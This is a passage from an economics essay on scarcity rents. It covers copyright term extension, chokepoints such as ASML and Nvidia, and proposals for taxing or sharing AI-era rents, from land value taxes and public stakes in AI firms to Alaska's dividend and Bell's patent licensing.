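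The extra years were worth far more to owners of old works than to anyone making new ones. Suppose a film earns $100 a year and its copyright is about to expire. At 7% interest, another 20 years of that income is worth about $1,060 today. For a company's new film with the same income, the extra 20 years would not begin for 75 years, so they are worth less than $7 today. Hardly anyone would make a film for an extra $7, and a longer copyright can't encourage the making of the old film, which already exists.

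Seventeen economists, including Milton Friedman and Kenneth Arrow, opposed the law in a brief to the Supreme Court. *The Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998* (Akerlof, Hahn and colleagues, 2002) concluded that the law's benefits were highly unlikely to exceed its costs. The court upheld the law in 2003 by seven votes to two.

The bill had met almost no resistance in Congress, where the Senate passed it by unanimous consent and the House by a voice vote. Dennis Karjala, a law professor who led the opposition, had hoped librarians and historians would help stop it, but their associations settled for minor changes, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee recounts in *Why Mickey Mouse's 1998 copyright extension probably won't happen again*.

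A writer on the copyright blog of Nova Southeastern University calls the story of a "Mickey Mouse Protection Act" a myth and says there were important policy reasons for the extension. One was that the European Union had already adopted a term of the author's life plus 70 years, but protected foreign works only for as long as their home countries did. American exporters therefore had an ordinary commercial reason to want the same term. The studios and labels were also lobbying for a law against online piracy, which Congress passed the same month, so not all of their donations were for the extension.

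Olson's argument explains why the other side stayed silent, whether or not the donations changed any votes. Each reader stood to lose a few dollars, and many of the people who would have adapted the old works were still children. Tullock's trap explains less about 1998, because Disney had created Mickey Mouse itself and had never paid anyone for the extra 20 years. It better explains why Congress has not taken those extra years back, since anyone who has bought an old catalogue since 1998 has paid for them. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, told Ars Technica (2018) that it would probably support a return to life plus 50 years "if it were politically feasible".

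When the added years of copyright were about to run out, the main owners did not ask for more. In January 2018 a spokesman for the record companies' trade association said an extension was "not something we are pursuing", according to Techdirt's *Copyright Maximalists Throw In The Towel On Term Extension*. Old works began entering the public domain again in 2019, and *Steamboat Willie* did so in 2024, although ProMarket had advised its readers not to count on it.

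By then the opposition had learned to organise. In January 2012 Wikipedia closed for a day to protest against the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA), which would have let courts order the blocking of foreign websites accused of piracy. Millions of people complained, and Congress shelved the bill that month. Daniel Nazer, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thought Hollywood had learned from the fight that the public would resist, according to Stanford CIS's *Why Mickey Mouse's 1998 copyright extension probably won't happen again*. People could easily complain by email, and in Google the buyers had the kind of large ally they had lacked in 1998. Disney also had less at stake, since it had bought Marvel and Lucasfilm and still owns its Mickey Mouse trademarks. It is hard to say which reason mattered most.

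Copyright owners have since tried to widen their rights instead of lengthening them, for example by claiming control over AI training. The law essay *A Law and Political Economy of Intellectual Property* argues that exclusive rights inherently tend to expand, because markets push owners to find new things to charge for.

### The power to refuse

The holder of a chokepoint can also refuse to supply someone, attach conditions or favour its friends. The antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) notes in *Market Power and Market Share in Antitrust Cases* that American courts sometimes define market power as the ability "to control prices or exclude competition". A company or country can have a good deal of power to exclude yet earn little from it.

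Suppose a supplier makes $1 of profit on a part, and the manufacturer that needs it makes $200 on each machine. If the manufacturer can't get the part elsewhere, withholding it costs the supplier $1 and the manufacturer $200. China's ban on gallium exports worked this way. The world's yearly output of gallium sells for well under $1 billion, far less than the electronics that need it. Similarly, OpenAI could choose which companies got GPT-4 early, even though it was losing money.

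Often a company earns the income while a government decides which customers it may sell to. The Dutch government, under American pressure, has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. According to Phenomenal World (2025), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had to lobby President Trump in person in 2025 to drop a ban on selling one of Nvidia's chips to China. Huang argued that America was better off with China depending on American chips. That is partly an argument about power, since a threat to cut off supplies works only on a customer who relies on them.

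A supplier that refuses customers too often will lose this power, because they will look for alternatives. Selling at a moderate price may preserve it for longer, which is one reason a low profit margin is a poor measure of how much power a supplier has.

Political power can also produce income. The sociologist Max Weber called profits made this way "political capitalism", and Morozov (2026) examines the term's recent revival in *Max Weber in Silicon Valley?*. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) explores what he considers an unlikely but very bad outcome, in which human-level AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. If it happened, voters could no longer count on a legislature to lift a limit.

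### How long chokepoints last

In *The Commanding Heights*, Manidis and Roberts (2026) write about how to capture the gains from AI. They expect new models to become commodities within months, and lasting wealth to go to whoever owns the scarce positions that AI must pass through to be useful. They cite as a precedent the great railway fortunes, which went to men who never built a locomotive. They argue that such a position, unlike a temporary bottleneck, becomes more entrenched as more activity depends on it.

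They accept that even these positions can fall when the economy changes. The investor Warren Buffett bought newspapers until 2012 and sold them all in 2020 for less than half of what he had paid. A greater problem is that their definition includes durability. If a position collapses, they can say it was only a bottleneck, which makes the definition hard to apply in advance. SK hynix may look entrenched today, but it was losing money three years ago.

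Rastogi (2026), in *The Battle for the Spoils of Intelligence, Part II*, expects the opposite, that large rents attract rivals, substitutes and regulators. His example is British coal. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons projected that consumption would grow 3.5% a year, which would have taken it to about 2.5 billion tonnes by 1961. Consumption peaked at 221 million tonnes in 1956 and had dropped to 18 million by 2016, because people switched to other fuels before the mines ran out. Nvidia's customers are looking for substitutes too. OpenAI is designing its own chips with Broadcom, and has agreed to use AMD's chips in return for the right to buy about a tenth of AMD's shares.

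Coal also shows how slow this can be, since the peak came 91 years after Jevons wrote. Substitutes may arrive sooner online. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*, cites TikTok, Grok and DeepSeek as evidence that dominant digital firms are vulnerable, because customers can switch easily or use several services at once. Rastogi himself notes that a grid connection or a 20-year power contract lasts much longer than an AI chip.

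Diamonds, medallions and recorded music fit Rastogi's view, except that regulators played only a small part. Governments had created two of those three limits. Building land in popular cities and places at elite colleges fit the view of Manidis and Roberts better. ASML may fit it too, though its monopoly is still young. Semaglutide gives little support to either view, because the law set in advance when its protection would end.

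An investor could do very well from a chokepoint even if Rastogi is right that it will eventually fall. At 8% interest, 30 years of steady rent is worth 90% as much today as the same rent paid forever. New York's taxi cap held for 74 years before Uber arrived, and De Beers's control lasted for most of the twentieth century.

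## Proposals to tax, share or break up scarcity rents

Rather than wait decades for a limit to fall, a government can tax the rent, give the public a share of it, or make the owner let competitors in. Taxing or sharing the rent changes who gets the money but usually leaves the good as scarce as before.

### Taxing what innovators earn

In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017), Korinek and Stiglitz define innovators' rents as what innovators earn beyond the cost of innovating. They think taxing these rents could help compensate workers who lose out to AI.

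In the worked example, a single seller with a unit cost of 2 made a profit of 2,401. If the government takes half of that profit, the seller's best price is still 51, because the price that maximizes the whole profit also maximizes the half the seller keeps. The tax raises 1,200.5 but does not change the price, so the same 49 people go without.

Such a tax can discourage invention if it ignores the cost of failed attempts. Suppose each attempt at an invention costs 1,000 and half of them fail. An attempt brings in about 1,200 on average, a gain of about 200. If the government takes half the profit on each success and ignores the failures, the average attempt loses about 150, and investors stop trying. If it also refunds half the cost of each failure, the average attempt still gains about 100. Large companies get something like this refund by deducting the cost of failures from other profits,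 but a start-up that goes bankrupt usually gets nothing.

Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that the largest rewards are necessary. In their view, Bill Gates would have worked and invested much the same if he had known the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

They also consider shorter patents, which bring prices down sooner but may slow innovation. A simple version of their formula gives the present value of workers' future income as a multiple of current output:

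Workers' income = (1 − i)(1 − b) ÷ (r − g)

Here i is the share of output that goes into investment, b is the share of the remaining output that innovators take, r is the discount rate and g is the growth rate. The figures below are only illustrations, with i at 20% and r at 5%.

| Patent length | Innovators' share (b) | Growth (g) | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very short | 5% | 1% | 19.0 |
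| Medium | 15% | 2% | 22.7 |
| Long | 30% | 2.5% | 22.4 |

Workers do best with the medium patent here, but if long patents raised growth to 3%, workers' income would be worth 28 times current output. The right length therefore depends on how much research responds to expected profit, and estimates of that response for drugs vary widely.

Lower prices also give the most help to people who have money to spend. Korinek and Stiglitz think spending programmes funded by high taxes on rent may do more good for low-skilled workers who lose from AI.

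### A tax on land values

Korinek and Stiglitz expect that if machines could do all human work and build more machines, something else in fixed supply, such as land, would eventually limit growth. Its owners would collect the gains. The government could then tax those gains without reducing the supply, because land, unlike an invention, does not have to be created.

A land value tax taxes what a plot would be worth with nothing built on it. Suppose an empty plot rents for $10,000 a year and investors want a 5% return, so it sells for $200,000. If the government takes 80% of the rent, the owner keeps $2,000 a year and a buyer will pay only $40,000. In theory the tenant still pays $10,000, because the landlord was already charging as much as tenants would pay and the tax does not make land any scarcer.

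The tax also applies to the value of permission to build, if the assessor counts it. Prince William County could have used it to collect part of the gain from its data-centre vote every year. But allowing more homes would still require rezoning.

A city could use the same approach for taxi permits by renting them out each year instead of selling them. The economist Robert Frank has proposed a steeply progressive tax on spending, partly to curb competition for status. If all the bidders for a seafront house have less to spend, the same family may still win it, at a lower price.

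One objection to a land value tax is that it is unfair to recent buyers. Whoever owns the plot when the government announces the tax loses $160,000, even if they bought it the week before with a $150,000 mortgage. This is Tullock's trap again. Postponing the tax for 20 years would still cut the price by about $60,000 immediately. Mill's answer was to tax only later increases in land value, although that would still hurt buyers who had paid extra because they expected those increases.

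Valuation is the other main difficulty. Few plots in a city are empty, so an assessor has to estimate what the land would fetch without its building. If the assessor puts this plot's rent at $13,000, an 80% tax on it comes to $10,400, which is more than the plot earns. A lower rate leaves more room for error. In 2017, Danish municipalities could charge between 1.6% and 3.4% of a plot's assessed value each year. A 2.4% rate would take about a third of this plot's rent and lower its price to about $135,000.

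### Danish house prices after 2007

In 2007 Denmark merged most of its 270 municipalities, leaving 98. Each merged municipality had to set a single land tax rate, so the rate rose in 139 areas and fell in 105 for reasons unrelated to their housing markets.

Høj, Rahbek Jørgensen and Schou (2017), in *Land Taxes and Housing Prices*, studied 211,209 sales of single-family homes between 2001 and 2008. They found that by 2007 an extra yearly tax of 0.1% of a home's value lowered its price by about 4.3%. A buyer who expected to pay the tax forever and discounted future payments at 2.3% a year would deduct the same amount (0.1% ÷ 0.023). They concluded that prices reflected the whole future tax, because 2.3% was in line with long-term interest rates after inflation, which were between 2% and 3%. They recommend changing such taxes gradually because the whole burden fell on whoever owned the home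 when the tax was announced.

Nielsson, Wroblewski and Yding (2024), in *The Incidence and Efficiency of Land Value Taxation*, examined the same reform and found no effect on prices. They compared repeated sales of the same homes in neighbouring areas and followed them until 2019. Their estimate would fit full capitalisation only if buyers discounted future taxes at 8% a year or more. With a method closer to the earlier one, they also found that higher taxes lowered prices, but the effect disappeared once they excluded holiday homes and controlled for how common these were in each area.

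The later study's finding on prices is more convincing because the study covers a longer period and accounts for the earlier result. Its explanation of why prices did not move is less convincing. Nielsson and colleagues suggest that Danish rent controls let landlords pass the tax on to tenants, but they also found no effect on single-family homes, most of which are owner-occupied.

If they are right, tenants and later buyers pay part of a land tax, contrary to the $10,000 example. Löffler and Siegloch (2024) found in *Welfare Effects of Property Taxation* that tenants in Germany bear 83% of the property tax through higher rents. That is weaker evidence about land taxes, because the German tax also covers buildings, and investors can respond by building less. Nielsson and colleagues found that the Danish land tax had no effect on how much housing people built. This supports the claim that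 a land tax does not discourage construction, but it is also evidence against the idea that the tax will push owners of empty plots to build.

### Shares in AI companies

A government can also try to collect future rent by owning part of the company that earns it. Four such plans attracted attention in 2026, though two came from companies or their owners acting on their own.

| Plan | What the public would get | Position in autumn 2026 | Votes |
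|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's fund | Benefits from 5% of the shares, perhaps more later | Shares transferred to a subsidiary | None |
| OpenAI stake | 5% for the US government | Reported talks in July | Not settled |
| Senator Sanders's bill | A one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, paid in shares | Introduced in June | Yes |
| Elon Musk's pledge | One SpaceX share for each American child | Promised for 2027 | Negligible |

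Anthropic has gone furthest, promising on 18 October to give 5% of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund if stockholders approve. It might use the fund for large donations to charities or payments to particular groups of people, according to its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026). In a stock-market filing of 26 October, quoted in Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the company said it had already contributed 846,840,960 shares and did not mention a stockholder vote. At the November listing price of $83, those shares were worth about $70 billion.

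Anthropic has not committed to paying anyone a particular sum by a particular date. The fund is an Anthropic subsidiary, and Anthropic's board decides what it pays out until the board approves another arrangement. The board may add up to 2% more each time the share price rises 50% above the last milestone, but it does not have to. Cellini (2026) points out in *A Share of the Rent* that private foundations must pay out 5% a year, but this type of company does not have to. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year and divided the money equally among Americans, each would get about $10 a year.

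The other plans are less certain. The Financial Times reported in July that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government a stake worth about $42.6 billion, as part of a plan for Washington to own 5% of each leading AI developer. By late October, Cellini had found no report of progress. Musk's promise would be worth about $146 a child at that month's price for SpaceX, which absorbed his AI company, xAI, in February. He had not said which children would qualify.

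Bernie Sanders's office estimates that his bill would create a fund of about $7 trillion. A one-time tax on shares cannot undo investments that companies have already made, but investors in the next technology may expect Congress to impose another one. A 5% stake would take less from investors, so it would raise less money and do less harm to research.

Stakes in AI laboratories may also miss much of the present rent, which goes to the companies that supply their chips and memory.

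### Alaska's oil dividend

Since the late 1970s, at least a quarter of Alaska's mineral royalties, mostly from oil, have gone into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an equal yearly dividend from the fund. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

The economists Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted mix of other states that had followed similar trends before the dividend began. They found no fall in overall employment, though the share of people working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. One explanation is that people spend the dividend locally, which creates jobs and offsets any wish to work less. A nationwide payment might not have the same effect, and one large enough to live on might lead more people to stop working.

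Matthew Berman and Random Reamey estimated that the dividend keeps 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans out of poverty each year. Brett Watson and colleagues found that in the four weeks after a payment, police in Anchorage recorded 10% more substance-abuse incidents but 8% fewer property crimes.

Paying every American $1,000 a year would cost about $340 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of its value each year would need about $6.8 trillion to cover that. This is close to the estimate for Sanders's bill and almost a hundred times the value of Anthropic's fund.

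Even a public dividend is not secure. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the dividend because falling oil prices had caused a budget deficit, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the full amount. Alaskans could vote the governor out, but the people Anthropic's fund might help cannot vote out its board.

### Income without a say

A share of the profit does not give anyone the right to use the product. The shares in Anthropic's fund carry no vote on general matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, which elects three of the seven directors. A separate trust elects the other four. The fund therefore cannot make Anthropic lower a price or supply a customer it has refused.

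Part-ownership can give the public a reason to want high prices. In the worked example, a 5% stake in the single seller brings in about 120. Even if the public owned the whole company, it would receive 2,401 in profit and 1,200.5 in buyers' gain, or about 3,600 in total, compared with the 4,802 buyers would gain under competition. To close that gap, a public owner would have to lower the price and lose dividend income.

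Sanders's bill would give a seven-member commission votes that it could use to block company decisions that harm the public, which might include refusing to supply certain customers. But a government that owned half of the leading AI companies and also decided which models could go on sale would lose money whenever it approved a strong competitor's model. Without firm rules on access, it might protect the companies it owned.

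### Free use of Bell's patents

Governments have also forced companies to share what they control. In 1949 the United States sued the parent of the Bell telephone system, accusing it of shutting competitors out of the market for telephone equipment. In the 1956 settlement, Bell agreed to license all of its nearly 8,000 existing patents free of charge, including those on the transistor.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) uses patent citations to measure how much other inventors then built on Bell's work, since inventors normally cite the patents they improve on. The study compares how often later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents from other companies, which the settlement did not affect. An earlier version estimated that free licensing raised this follow-on innovation by 17%, mainly through young and small companies.

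The increase occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still owned most of the telephone network and bought its equipment from its own subsidiary, so a rival that could use Bell's patents for free had few customers to sell to. Martin Watzinger and Monika Schnitzer found that American patenting in telecommunications rose by 19% after the 1984 break-up of Bell, which separated the local telephone companies from the equipment business. They found that companies unrelated to Bell drove the increase.

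Letting competitors use patents for free helps most where the patents were keeping them out. Free use of Nvidia's patents would not give a rival manufacturing capacity at TSMC, and ASML's rivals lack know-how that isn't in any patent. A compulsory licence can do more for a drug, though data exclusivity may still delay a copy.

The settlement covered inventions Bell had already made, so it could not have prevented them. It might have discouraged later research, but Bell was a regulated monopoly and could recover much of its research cost through telephone bills. A start-up that expected to give its patents away would have no such income.

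### Antitrust for chips and cloud services

Antitrust law can stop cartels, harmful mergers and contracts that exclude competitors. US antitrust law does not prohibit a company from charging a high price for something it obtained fairly.

Nvidia has faced several investigations. American regulators sued in 2021 to stop it from buying Arm, whose designs many competing chipmakers use, and Nvidia gave up the purchase two months later. In September 2025 China's regulator said Nvidia had broken conditions attached to an earlier acquisition. That case came during a trade dispute between China and the United States, so it is hard to tell how much of it was about competition.

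In cloud computing, regulators have focused on what it costs customers to switch providers. Britain's competition authority concluded in July 2025 that Amazon's and Microsoft's strong positions were harming competition, and recommended an investigation that could lead to special rules for them. The European Commission opened investigations into the two companies that November. From 12 January 2027, the EU's Data Act will ban cloud companies from charging customers to switch to a competitor. The ban should help customers who can easily move their data, but not those who would also have to rewrite their software.

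Breaking up a company does little to lower prices if the industry lacks capacity. In the capped market of the worked example, the price is 60 whether one firm or forty hold the right to sell the 40 units. Splitting SK hynix in two would not increase the supply of memory chips this year. It could help in a later slump, when more sellers would find it harder to coordinate limits on output, but two smaller companies might each struggle to pay for the next factory.

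### When the rent goes abroad

Most countries buy AI from foreign companies. If a British firm pays £100 for an American AI service, it can deduct the £100 from its taxable profit. The American company may earn a large profit on the sale, but British corporation tax usually doesn't apply to that profit.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) models a country that pays for foreign AI. In the simulation, AI rent equal to about an eighth of the country's output goes to foreign owners, who gradually acquire about 70% of its capital. Taxes on company profits, robots or computing largely miss this rent, but a tax on foreign companies' sales in the country, or on payments leaving it, reaches the rent. These results depend on assumptions about a hypothetical economy, including the size of the rent, but the profit would also appear abroad under present tax rules.

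In theory, a sales tax hardly changes the price of a product that costs almost nothing to supply. With a 10% tax, the single seller with a unit cost of 2 would raise its price only from 51 to about 51.1, and the government would collect about 250. But direct costs take up most of OpenAI's revenue, so a 10% tax on its sales would fall largely on those costs and not on rent.

Some American politicians and executives have proposed taxing tokens instead. Wossnig reports the objection that AI companies define their own tokens and could count fewer of them. Prices also vary too much for a fixed charge. A tax of $1 per million tokens would raise a price of $5 by 20% and a price of $0.10 by 1,000%.

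Britain has taxed the local revenue of large search engines, social networks and online marketplaces at 2% since 2020, and Google and Amazon responded by raising some charges to British customers. Foreign governments may also retaliate. Canada dropped a similar tax in June 2025 after President Trump broke off trade talks over it.

The American plans for public stakes in AI companies would mostly benefit Americans. A user in Kenya would pay the same price for ChatGPT whether or not the US government owned 5% of OpenAI. Other governments can buy shares in listed AI companies, as Norway's oil fund does, but the share price already includes the rent investors expect, so they would gain only if the companies beat those expectations. The shares would still offer some protection if AI profits grew at the expense of wages and tax revenue at home.

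A country can remove some limits on supply within its borders without the cooperation of the owner's government. It can shorten patent terms as far as its treaties allow, or let local firms run open-weight models. But it cannot order TSMC to build it a factory, and if it weakens protection for foreign inventions, it leaves buyers in other countries to pay for the research.
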